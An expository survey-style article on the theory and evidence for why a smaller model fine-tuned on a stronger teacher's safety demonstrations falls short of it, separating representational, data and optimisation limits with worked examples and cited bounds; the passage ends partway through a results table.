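# Representational limits and data limits in fine-tuning for safety on a stronger teacher's demonstrations

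## What a learner can be taught by a stronger teacher, and the terms needed

Developers often make a language model, the learner (often called the "student"), safer by training it on examples of good behaviour written by another model, the teacher. Each example, called a demonstration, consists of a request and the teacher's answer. The learner seldom behaves exactly like its teacher after training. It may be incapable of the teacher's behaviour however it is trained, the demonstrations may be consistent with several different behaviours, or the training procedure may fail to find a good solution that exists.

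Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, studied a typical case. Their smallest learner has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Their teacher has 14 billion and writes out its reasoning before it answers. They sorted 10,000 harmful queries by category of harm and gave the teacher each query with written safety rules for its category to reason about. They then deleted the rules from every example, used a third model to filter out harmful answers, and trained the learner on what remained. In a second round they combined 1,500 reasoned answers to jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to slip past safety training) with direct answers to 1,000 plainly harmful queries and 1,750 ordinary ones, so that the learner would not reason through every query.

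The teacher's input included the rules, but they are deleted from the learner's input, which leaves only the query. The learner therefore has to store whatever it needs from the rules in its parameters.

### Policies and policy classes

In this field a policy is not a document. It is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a language model is one. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, set this out for text: the situation is the request plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

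$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the request, y the answer, θ the parameters, and H the horizon, the number of tokens or steps in one demonstration. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for an agent that acts in an environment, but there the situation includes the task and everything the agent has observed and done so far.

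A learner's policy class is the set of all policies it can express by changing its trainable parameters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, froze their learners' original parameters and trained only small added matrices, about 0.5% of the total, which gives a narrower class than training every parameter would. What the learner can perceive also restricts the class. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, describe a human driver who reads hand gestures at a junction and a self-driving car that cannot recognise them. Because the car does not receive that signal, no setting of its parameters will make it respond to the gestures.

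By this definition, every setting of θ gives a policy in the class, so training within a fixed class cannot produce a policy outside it, whatever the method or the number and quality of demonstrations. The target policy is realizable if it is in the class. Otherwise, learning is misspecified, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues write that the remaining error "cannot be improved by a better algorithm or more computation". Only a change to the class itself, such as unfreezing more parameters, could remove it.

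This is close to a tautology, and on its own it settles very little. Two different networks will hardly ever agree on the probability of every token in every context, so on a strict reading nearly all learning from a teacher is misspecified. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from the same admission about machine learning in general, that the ideal function is unlikely to lie in the family one has chosen. They then split the excess error into three parts:

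$$E = E_{\text{app}} + E_{\text{est}} + E_{\text{opt}}$$

The gap between a learner and its teacher can have three sources. Approximation error, or the representational limit, is the gap between the teacher and the best model in the class available to the learner, and it remains however many demonstrations there are. Estimation error, or the data limit, arises when the demonstrations are too few or too narrow to identify that best model. The optimisation limit is the error that remains when training fails to find a good model even though the demonstrations point to it. Theory can bound some of these errors, but a measured gap between teacher and learner is a single number that does not show which of them caused it.

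### Supervised fine-tuning and the kinds of distillation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given example outputs. It adjusts θ to make the following loss small, averaged over the pairs of request x and answer y in the training set:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The formula is the same whoever wrote y. When a teacher model wrote it, SFT is also the simplest kind of distillation, which means training a learner to reproduce a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. Both rounds of training in *EASE* are distillation from sampled text, so at each position the learner trains on only the one token the teacher produced. If the teacher would open a refusal with "Sorry" 60% of the time and with "I" 40% of the time, a single demonstration shows only one of these openings.

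Distillation from output probabilities passes on the whole spread. At each position the learner tries to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token, and the usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a q(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{q(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

where q is the teacher's policy, s the text so far and a a candidate token. This carries more information per token, but it needs access that a commercial teacher may not give. Zhang and colleagues had to work from text alone because the company behind their teacher, OpenAI, does not expose that model's probabilities.

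The divergence is not symmetric, so when the learner cannot match the teacher exactly, the order of the two distributions determines which imperfect policy counts as nearest. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher whose probability distribution has two separate peaks and a learner that can form only one. When the teacher comes first, as in the formula above, the best learner spreads across both peaks and puts much of its probability in the valley between them, where the teacher rarely goes. When the order is reversed, the best learner settles on one peak and ignores the other. The choice matters for safety because the valley could contain answers the teacher would almost never give.

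Both kinds of distillation described so far usually train the learner on text it did not write, but in use the learner continues its own text. Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and every demonstration of such a request begins with a refusal. If the learner nevertheless opens with "Sure thing", nothing in the training set shows it how to switch to a refusal. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the learner write the text and the teacher score or correct it token by token. Agarwal and colleagues let the training text come from a fixed dataset, the learner's own writing or a mixture of the two. The learner must already write well enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful. Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can give misleading feedback after a mistake it would not have made itself.

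### Where safety training uses a model's demonstrations

An early and influential use is the supervised stage of constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). They start with a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts that crowdworkers wrote to elicit harmful answers. They then ask the model to criticise its answer against a written principle and revise it. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommends an app, then notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advises against it. After several rounds, with principles drawn at random, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the final revisions and, to keep it helpful, on the helpful model's answers to requests that crowdworkers wrote to test helpfulness. A separate stage of reinforcement learning follows,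 in which the model's own attempts are scored.

Deliberative alignment keeps the reasoning in the training data. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI places the relevant part of its safety specification before a conversation, has a reasoning model write its reasoning and answer, then removes the specification and fine-tunes on the rest. Because the reasoning cites the specification, the learner picks up both its content and a way of applying it. Reinforcement learning again comes afterwards. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI carried the supervised stage over to GPT-5. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar step at Anthropic. The researchers generate answers under extra instructions, delete the instructions before training, and in some datasets have a model rewrite each answer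 to fit the company's constitution for its models.

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method to distill refusals. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, then fine-tuned learners of 2 to 8 billion parameters on those answers, with no reasoning included.

A stronger teacher need not be a larger one. In constitutional AI, the teacher's advantage is a few extra steps of criticism, and in deliberative alignment it is a text in the prompt. The teacher in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) is a frozen copy of the learner with helpful context added. Its policy is not guaranteed to be realizable by the learner, even though the two networks are identical, because the policy depends on the added text and the learner has to reproduce it without that text. Still, when a learner falls short of its teacher, there is much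 less reason to blame the learner's size if the two are copies of one network than if the teacher has 14 billion parameters and the learner has 1.5 billion.

### Four sets of policies

A learner that does not match its teacher may still be safe. Four sets of policies help distinguish failing to match the teacher from being unsafe, and the wifi request can illustrate each set.

A learner's policy class is the set of policies it can represent. If a learner reads only the last 4,000 tokens of a conversation, its policy class does not include refusing a request because the user said 5,000 tokens ago that the network belongs to a neighbour.

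Training can reach a policy if the learner can represent it and the given method finds it from the given starting model within the training budget. A learner that explains how to commit a break-in will still do so after five tiny updates, even if some setting of its parameters would make it refuse.

A policy is consistent with the demonstrations if it gives the teacher's answer to every request in the training set. If all the demonstrations are in English, "refuse to help with break-ins" and "refuse to help with break-ins when the request is in English" fit them equally well, and more English demonstrations would not distinguish the two policies. Slutzky and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner agrees perfectly with its teacher on every training task, then ask how far the learner and teacher can differ on other tasks.

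A policy is acceptably safe if it meets some standard of conduct, whether or not it resembles the teacher. One model might decline the wifi request in a sentence, another might decline and then explain how to secure a router, and both would pass. For agents, Slutzky and colleagues write one such standard as a list of states the agent must never enter, which many policies can satisfy. Yuan and colleagues likewise train for three acceptable kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

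By definition, the learner can represent any policy that training can reach, but no other relation among these sets holds by definition. The teacher's own policy is consistent with its demonstrations, but the learner may be unable to represent it, and it may not be acceptable. For example, the teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refuses nearly every harmless request as well as harmful ones, and the learner distilled from it is better because it did not copy that behavior.

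Many different ways of behaving are safe, and developers hope the teacher's is one of them. A learner can reason less well than its teacher, write duller refusals and give up on hard but harmless questions, and still be safe. But a learner could also agree with its teacher on 999 requests in 1,000 and give out dangerous instructions on the last, which would barely lower its score on an average measure of imitation.

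The standard needs to include a minimum level of usefulness. Bai and colleagues observe that an assistant that answers everything with "I don't know" is harmless but worthless, and almost any network can represent that behavior. Representational limits become interesting only when the learner has to distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should help with.

### Three views of what binds

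Researchers who compress large models into small ones tend to think the learner's capacity is the main limit. Shi and colleagues, for example, suspect that small models struggle with reasoning too complex for them, which would explain the "capacity gap", in which a much stronger teacher can produce a worse learner than a moderately stronger one. People who build training sets more often think the demonstrations are the main limit, and Kutasov and colleagues call the quality and diversity of the data crucial. A third view, common among those who study what fine-tuning leaves unchanged in a model, is that the model already has the safe policy and training only needs to select it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) argue along these lines in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that distilled learners can behave more safely than a single sampled answer shows.

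The camps overlap. Kutasov and colleagues also hope that training on some traits of a character will bring out the rest, which is a selection argument. The camps disagree most about whether the next effort should go into a larger learner, better demonstrations or a better way of drawing out existing behaviour.

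## How theory separates the limits of the policy class from the limits of the sample

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues adapt Bottou and Bousquet's three-way split to imitation. They split the performance gap between teacher and learner into optimisation error, finite-sample error (the data limit) and misspecification error (the representational limit).

On paper it is possible to isolate the last two. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues do so with a procedure they call STILE, a tournament that compares the policies in a finite class pair by pair. It keeps the policy whose distribution over situations and actions comes closest to the demonstrations, as measured by whichever test shows the largest difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy satisfies

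$$V(\pi_T)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;3L\Delta+\tilde O\!\left(L\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here π_T is the teacher, π̂ is the learned policy, and V is a policy's expected total reward. Π is the policy class, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. Each policy produces its own distribution of situations and actions. Δ is the distance, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, between the teacher's distribution and the closest one that a policy in Π produces. N is the number of demonstrations, which in this setting are single pairs of a situation and the teacher's action. L is 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so L serves as the horizon. Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

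The first term depends only on the nearest policy in the class. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the discounted total is at most 10. If the nearest policy is 0.02 away from the teacher, the first term is 0.6 however many demonstrations there are. The second term halves each time N quadruples.

There is no term for optimisation error because STILE searches the policy class exhaustively, which also makes it impractical for neural networks. Even a class of a million policies has about 500 billion pairs to compare. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the task, an algorithm may need a number of queries exponential in the horizon to find a nearly optimal policy, even if it can look up the value of any action under the teacher's policy. So even with enough demonstrations to identify a good policy, there may be no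 practical way to find it.

### When the class contains the teacher

If the teacher's policy is in the class, the misspecification term is zero and the only statistical question is how many demonstrations it takes to pick that policy out. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, answer it for a learner that minimises log loss, as supervised fine-tuning does. With probability at least 1 − δ,

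$$D_H^2\!\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi_T}\right)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

P^π is the distribution over complete requests and answers when π does the answering, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The symbol δ is again the chance that the guarantee fails, because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's distribution and the teacher's:

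$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_z\left(\sqrt{P(z)}-\sqrt{Q(z)}\right)^2$$

It is 0 when the two distributions agree on every sequence z and 2 when they have no sequence in common.

For a class of about a million policies (2^20), with δ = 0.01 and a target distance of 0.01, about 3,700 demonstrations are enough (2 ln(2^20/0.01)/0.01 ≈ 3,694). Doubling the class to two million policies adds only about 140 demonstrations, because the number grows with the logarithm of the class size, whereas halving the target distance doubles it.

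The safety guarantee at a squared distance of 0.01 depends on whether the teacher ever errs. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, show that if all the teacher's answers are acceptable, the learner's rate of unacceptable answers is at most the squared distance. So 3,700 demonstrations are enough to guarantee at most one unacceptable answer in 100, averaged over requests of the kind in the training set. Guaranteeing at most one in 10,000 takes about 370,000. If the teacher sometimes errs, the general guarantee is weaker, because the two error rates can differ by up to the unsquared distance, here 10 percentage points.

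The horizon H does not appear in the bound. Older analyses counted errors step by step. After its first mistake, a learner may face a situation that no demonstration covers, and every later step can then go wrong, so the bound on lost reward grew with H² when each step earned its own reward. Foster and colleagues instead treat a whole demonstration as one draw from a distribution. For a teacher that always acts the same way in a given situation, they ask whether the learner departs from the teacher anywhere in the sequence. The probability of a departure is the same whether the teacher or the learner generates the sequence, so moving from the teacher's text to the learner's own adds no error.

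The number of demonstrations needed can still depend on H through the size of the class. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, applies the same parameters at every position. If a learner instead chose separately among a million rules at each of 100 positions, log|Π| would be 100 times larger and the worked example would need about 278,000 demonstrations. Foster and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in experiments where learner and teacher had the same architecture, so the class was sure to contain the target. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the learner's shortfall. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall and the norms of the teacher's weights both grew with length. The researchers interpreted the larger norms as a sign that longer strings require a more complex class.

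These numbers are no use for planning a real training run. If every setting of 1.5 billion 32-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, the bound requires more than six trillion demonstrations, whereas developers fine-tune such models on thousands. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and in practice explores only a small part of the class. The bound is useful because it shows that the error goes to zero as n grows, provided the teacher is in the class and training finds the minimum of the loss.

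### When the class lacks the teacher

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens to this guarantee when no policy in the class matches the teacher. Some error is then unavoidable, so they compare the learner with the best policy in its class:

$$D_H^2\!\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi_T}\right)\;\le\; C_{\text{apx}}\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2\!\left(P^{\pi},P^{\pi_T}\right)+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2(n)$$

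The last term shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrations grows, leaving the best policy's error multiplied by the approximation factor C_apx. If C_apx = 1, a learner with unlimited demonstrations does as well as the best policy in its class. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C_apx can be proportional to H for ordinary next-token training.

A class of two policies shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher always gives the same 2,000-token answer to a given request. The "rare-failure" policy copies the teacher on 999 requests in 1,000. On the remaining request, it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of one half, so it almost never completes the right answer. The "coin-flip" policy gets the first token of every answer wrong half the time and otherwise copies the teacher.

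The rare-failure policy has an average log loss of 0.001 × 2,000 × ln 2, or 1.39, while the coin-flip policy has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training by log loss therefore selects the coin-flip policy, and more demonstrations only make that choice more certain. Yet the coin-flip policy goes wrong 500 times as often, and its squared Hellinger distance from the teacher is 0.59, against 0.002 for the rare-failure policy. This happens because log loss adds up over tokens, so one long failed answer can outweigh hundreds of short mistakes. If answers were shorter than 1,000 tokens, training would select the rare-failure policy instead.

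The objective causes this problem, and in principle a different objective avoids it. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt the ρ-estimator from statistics, which compares two policies by the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole demonstration. The estimator passes this ratio through a function whose values stay between −1 and 1, so the penalty for a failed answer is at most 1, whatever its length. In the example, it selects the rare-failure policy. In general, its approximation factor is a constant, and the number of demonstrations it needs is of the same order as in the realizable case. Ordinary demonstrations therefore already contain the information needed to avoid the amplification.

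The ρ-estimator is impractical for large networks because it has to minimise and maximise over the policy class at once. Methods that fit one position after another, with a separate loss at each, need less computation, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any such method can have an error of order H times that of the best policy in the class, even with unlimited data. Their construction uses a class with no shared parameters in which the best policy's error is only 2^−H, so even H times that error is negligible. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee for these methods, but it does not show that they usually fail.

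The other result concerns a simple kind of language model in which each token's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. If it is hard to recover a hidden parity rule (whether an odd number of certain bits are set) from noisy examples, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, then no polynomial-time algorithm for these models can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of H. This does not rule out a factor such as √H. With a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues can reduce the factor to about H/K in polynomial time, for any fixed K, by learning K tokens as a block.

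The hardness proof does not cover a learner that sees the teacher's probabilities, as in distillation from output probabilities. Such a learner can use a modified log loss that averages its own and the teacher's probabilities for each whole answer. This loss has a constant factor, but no efficient way to minimise it is known. Access to the teacher's probabilities could therefore matter for reasons beyond the extra information they provide per token.

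There is also a condition under which ordinary log loss is enough. Foster and colleagues measure the distance from the teacher to a policy in the class by the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(P^{\pi_T}\,\|\,P^{\pi})=\sum_z\frac{P^{\pi_T}(z)^2}{P^{\pi}(z)}-1$$

If some policy in the class has a divergence of at most ε, the learner's loss of reward is of order log(|Π|/δ)/n + ε, with no factor of H when total reward has a fixed range. This condition is demanding because the divergence squares the teacher's probability and divides by the policy's, so a policy meets it only if it never gives one of the teacher's answers far too little probability, even on rare requests. The coin-flip policy has a divergence of 1, which is too large for a useful guarantee. The rare-failure policy behaves correctly 99.9% of the time, but its divergence is a number about 600 digits long.

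Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, object that the factor of H comes from the choice of distance. Under KL divergence with the teacher as the first argument, which log loss minimises, the approximation factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. The horizon then appears in the estimation term, which is proportional to H/n and so shrinks with more data. Their proof requires a limit on how far any policy in the class can underestimate the probability of the teacher's tokens.

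The mathematics in the two papers is consistent. The coin-flip policy is the closer of the two policies in KL divergence, and log loss correctly selects it. But safety usually depends on how often a model misbehaves, and by that measure the coin-flip policy is a bad choice. The amplification in Rohatgi and colleagues' theorem is therefore a real risk for safety training, even if it disappears under a different measure. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) proves bounds with the same two terms for the reversed divergence used in on-policy distillation.

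### A teacher with two flags

Long answers are not needed for misspecification to do harm. Suppose each request carries two flags, x₁ and x₂. Each is 1 when set and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. The flags might record that a request mentions a dangerous chemical and that it comes from an account registered to a laboratory. The teacher refuses when exactly one flag is set. The learner is a logistic model, which weighs the flags separately and refuses with probability

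$$p(x_1,x_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}$$

No choice of b, w₁ and w₂ reproduces the teacher. To favour refusal when only one flag is set, b + w₁ and b + w₂ must both be positive, so their sum, 2b + w₁ + w₂, must be positive. To favour answering in the other two cases, b and b + w₁ + w₂ must both be negative, so their sum, which is also 2b + w₁ + w₂, must be negative, a contradiction.

The class contains rules that are right in three cases out of four, such as refusing whenever at least one flag is set, which fails only when both are. Minimizing log loss instead produces a learner that refuses every request with probability p = ½. At the minimum, the average of p − y must be zero over all requests, over those with the first flag set, and over those with the second set, where y is 1 if the teacher refuses and 0 if not. The teacher refuses exactly half the time in each of these groups,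 so p = ½ everywhere meets all three conditions. The loss is convex and has only one minimum, so b, w₁ and w₂ must all be zero.

Its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. A version of the three-in-four rule that is 95% sure of the right action in the three cases it gets right has b = −2.94 and w₁ = w₂ = 5.89. It refuses with probability 0.9999 when both flags are set, where the teacher always answers, and this mistake raises its average loss to 2.25. More demonstrations do not help, because four million contain the same four cases in the same proportions as four thousand.

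The learner therefore gets half of its answers wrong, and only half of those errors are due to the class. Any learner in this class that always takes its more probable action is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The errors on another quarter of the answers come from training on log loss when the goal is accuracy. Someone who measured only log loss would attribute the whole gap to the class.

Rules that agree with the teacher on three of four requests can also differ in safety. Two of these rules refuse a request that the teacher answers, and the other two answer a request that the teacher refuses. All four get the same score for agreement with the teacher.

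A logistic learner can represent the teacher's rule almost exactly if it first writes one token, z, which is 1 when both flags are set and 0 otherwise. It can compute z from x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, which is positive only when both flags are set. It can then base its decision on x₁ + x₂ − 2z − 0.5, which is positive when exactly one flag is set and negative otherwise. Multiplying both expressions by a large constant brings the probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. This requires one extra token and a few extra weights. The demonstrations must also include z so that the learner has examples of the intermediate step. Written reasoning may enlarge the class of policies a real model can represent in a similar way.

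### A simple standard in place of a simple teacher

The bounds so far concern how closely a learner matches its teacher, which is more than safety requires. There may be thousands of good ways to word a refusal, and a teacher's habits in choosing among them can be much harder to describe than the standard that all of them meet. Joshi and colleagues therefore assume that the standard of correctness, a function r(x, y) that scores answer y to request x, is in a limited class R. If the demonstrator always answers correctly, this is strictly weaker than assuming that the demonstrator's policy is in a known, limited class.

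Maximising likelihood, which is the same as minimising log loss, can then fail. Suppose a strict candidate standard requires a model to refuse every request in some category, while a lenient one allows it to either refuse or help. The strict standard is correct, and every demonstration is a refusal, which is consistent with both standards. A learner that maximises likelihood over all policies allowed by either standard will copy the refusals on requests it has seen. On a new request it may help, because doing so does not lower the likelihood of the training set.

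A smaller policy class does not solve the problem. Suppose the learner considers only one policy per standard, and each policy picks uniformly at random among the answers its standard accepts. Standard A accepts 101 answers and standard B accepts 100, with one answer in common. If the demonstrator always gives that shared answer, its probability is 1/101 under A's policy and 1/100 under B's, so maximum likelihood selects B. If A is the true standard, the learner is right one time in 100, and more demonstrations will not change its choice.

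Joshi and colleagues give a different algorithm that goes through the demonstrations once and does not try to match the demonstrator's distribution. If the demonstrator is always correct, the algorithm's error after m demonstrations is of order log|R|/m, where |R| is the number of candidate standards, however many possible answers there are. With a million candidate standards and a target error of 1%, that is 1,400 demonstrations, up to a constant factor.

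This makes the data limit look less severe for safety than for imitation, provided a short list of candidate standards includes the right one. The representational limit remains. The guarantee does not restrict the learner's policy, so the algorithm may give whatever answer it calculates to be best, but a small network may be unable to calculate or produce that answer.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, show what can happen when the learner's policy is restricted. In their theorem the teacher is perfect and the learner's class contains a perfect policy, but not the teacher's. The teacher mostly gives a correct answer that the learner cannot produce, and only occasionally the correct answer that it can. In the worst case, the error of any method that learns from N demonstrations alone is at least of order

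$$\min\!\left\{1,\;\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

where C is the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy in the class gives an answer and the probability that the teacher gives it. Suppose a small model can manage only a plain refusal, and the teacher refuses plainly once in 100 answers and otherwise with an elaborate argument. Then C is 100, and the learner may need about 100 times as many demonstrations as it would from a teacher that always refused plainly. A limit on what the learner can represent has become a shortage of usable data, and a different teacher could relieve it without any change to the learner.

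### Signatures of each limit

Developers can look for the cause of a gap between teacher and learner by varying the data, the learner or the training and seeing how the gap changes, because each limit has a typical pattern.

| Main limit | Fit to a large training set | Error on new requests of the same kind as demonstrations increase | Effect of a larger learner | Effect of longer training or a new starting point |
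|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Poor | Flattens above zero | Falls if the larger class contains a better policy | None |
| Data | Good | Keeps falling | Little, or worse | Little |
| Optimisation | Poor | Flattens above zero | May fall, if the larger network is easier to train | May fall |

A poor fit to the training demonstrations is evidence that a lack of data is not the problem, because the learner is failing on examples it has already seen. A teacher that varies its wording has some log loss even on its own answers, so the learner's loss should be compared with the teacher's rather than with zero. The training set also has to be large enough to expose the limit of the policy class. The two-flag learner can fit any three of the four cases almost perfectly, so its limit shows only when the data include all four. When a class is too small, training error tends to rise as demonstrations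 are added, while error on new requests falls, until both approach the lowest error the class can achieve.

A curve that is still falling suggests a data limit, at least for the range of sizes tested. It does not show where the curve will level off, since an estimation term can hide a floor until the term shrinks to about the floor's height.

A flat curve is harder to interpret because either a representational limit or an optimisation limit can produce it. The logistic learner from the two-flag example has the same flat curve as a network that has a hidden layer large enough to express the teacher's rule but starts with every weight at zero. When this network is trained by gradient descent on equal numbers of the four cases, its hidden units give the same output for every request and its errors in the four cases cancel. Every gradient is therefore exactly zero, and the weights never move.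 Both learners refuse half the time on every request and have a loss of ln 2, however many demonstrations they receive. The logistic learner has no setting with a lower loss, but the network does, and random starting weights would give it a chance of finding one.

The bounds above cover only new requests drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrations. If the test requests differ from the training requests, as when developers train a learner on English refusals and test it in Thai, a flat curve can still reflect a data limit. Adding a different kind of demonstration is then a better way to check for a data limit than adding more of the same.

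Enlarging the learner does not settle the question either. A larger network can represent more policies, but it may also be easier to train, so either could explain an improvement. A larger policy class also raises log|Π|, which can increase the data limit and hide a gain from the added policies. If a larger learner does no better, its class may still lack a good policy, or training may still fail to find one.

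A more direct test uses a target that the learner can certainly represent. Zhang, Gai and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning on arithmetic and mathematics problems, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the starting models on the trained models' answers. The copies matched their teachers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers also used a much stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the learner fell well short of it. They attribute the shortfall to misspecification, meaning that the learner's policy class does not contain the teacher's policy. The first result shows that their training works when the target is in the class. But those teachers were also only a limited amount of training away from the learner's starting point, which made them easy to reach. Switching to the stronger teacher changes both properties at once, so the experiment cannot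 show which one caused the shortfall.

All these tests depend on what the error curve measures. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Zhang, Gai and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The models' accuracy differed by 5.5 percentage points, but their distributions of answer length alone differed by 30% in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that the two models assign to any set of lengths). A learner's distance from the teacher could therefore level off at a high value because the learner writes in a different style, while its rate of unsafe answers is still falling.

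## The view that the learner's capacity is the limit

A language model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers typically adds a thousandth as much text or less. Researchers who see capacity as the main limit conclude that demonstrations can pass on a teacher's style but little of the knowledge and reasoning behind it.

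A teacher might refuse to explain how to combine two cleaning products because it has learned that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. To a learner without that fact, the demonstration shows only that a question about cleaning was refused. The learner can then either refuse every question of that kind or guess. More demonstrations would supply such facts one at a time, and there are too many to cover. A more capable learner would already have most of them and only need to learn how to act on them.

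"Capacity" is a loose term in this argument. A learner may lack the fact because its network is too small to store it (a representational limit) or because its pretraining text never contained it (a data limit at an earlier stage). Much of the evidence for this view does not separate the two.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, asked whether freely available models could catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT by copying its answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations users had posted online.

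The first results showed the learners following instructions far better than before fine-tuning. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best learner's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On tests with definite answers, however, more imitation data left the learners' scores flat or lowered them. These tests covered exam questions, programming, school mathematics and factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter learner's score fell from 20% to 15% and the 7-billion-parameter learner's from 17% to 10%. Larger base models, though, scored steadily higher on all four tests.

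The crowdworkers had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. When Gudibande and colleagues asked their best learner how one type of learning algorithm improves on another, it confidently gave an overview, a numbered list and a summary, but the content was wrong throughout. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends. This matters for safety work too, because a rater can infer very little from a polite and well-organised refusal about whether the model can recognise a dangerous request.

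The researchers concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. In their view, fine-tuning mainly trains a model to extract what it already knows. They add that training a learner on answers beyond its knowledge may be a mistake, because this teaches it to guess.

However, one experiment by Gudibande and colleagues counts against blaming the network. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions and trained the learners on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter learner's score rose from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Its policy class therefore contained a much better policy for this task than the one broad imitation had produced. Six thousand examples cannot cover Wikipedia, so most of the gain probably came from facts the model had already stored. The comparison of sizes is also confounded,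 because GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in their pretraining text as well as in size, and Gudibande and colleagues say they use size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model.

These findings are thus good evidence that cheap fine-tuning does not make up for weak pretraining, but only weak evidence that a 13-billion-parameter network could not have represented the missing knowledge. A developer who cannot repeat the pretraining may not care about the difference, since the practical advice either way is to start from a better model.

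### Small learners and strong reasoners

The claim of a capacity gap is more surprising, because it makes the strongest available teacher a risky choice. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) reported that the largest teacher did not produce the best learner. They believed they were the first to study this effect.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for this limit in written reasoning. They gathered solutions from pairs of teachers to 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and kept only the problems that both teachers had solved. They then trained ten learners from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, for two epochs (passes through the data). In one comparison, both teachers had 32 billion parameters,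 but one wrote long reasoning, with reconsideration and changes of approach, and the other wrote short solutions. In the other comparison, the teachers had 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the Qwen learners' average percentage scores on five mathematics tests.

| Learner | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
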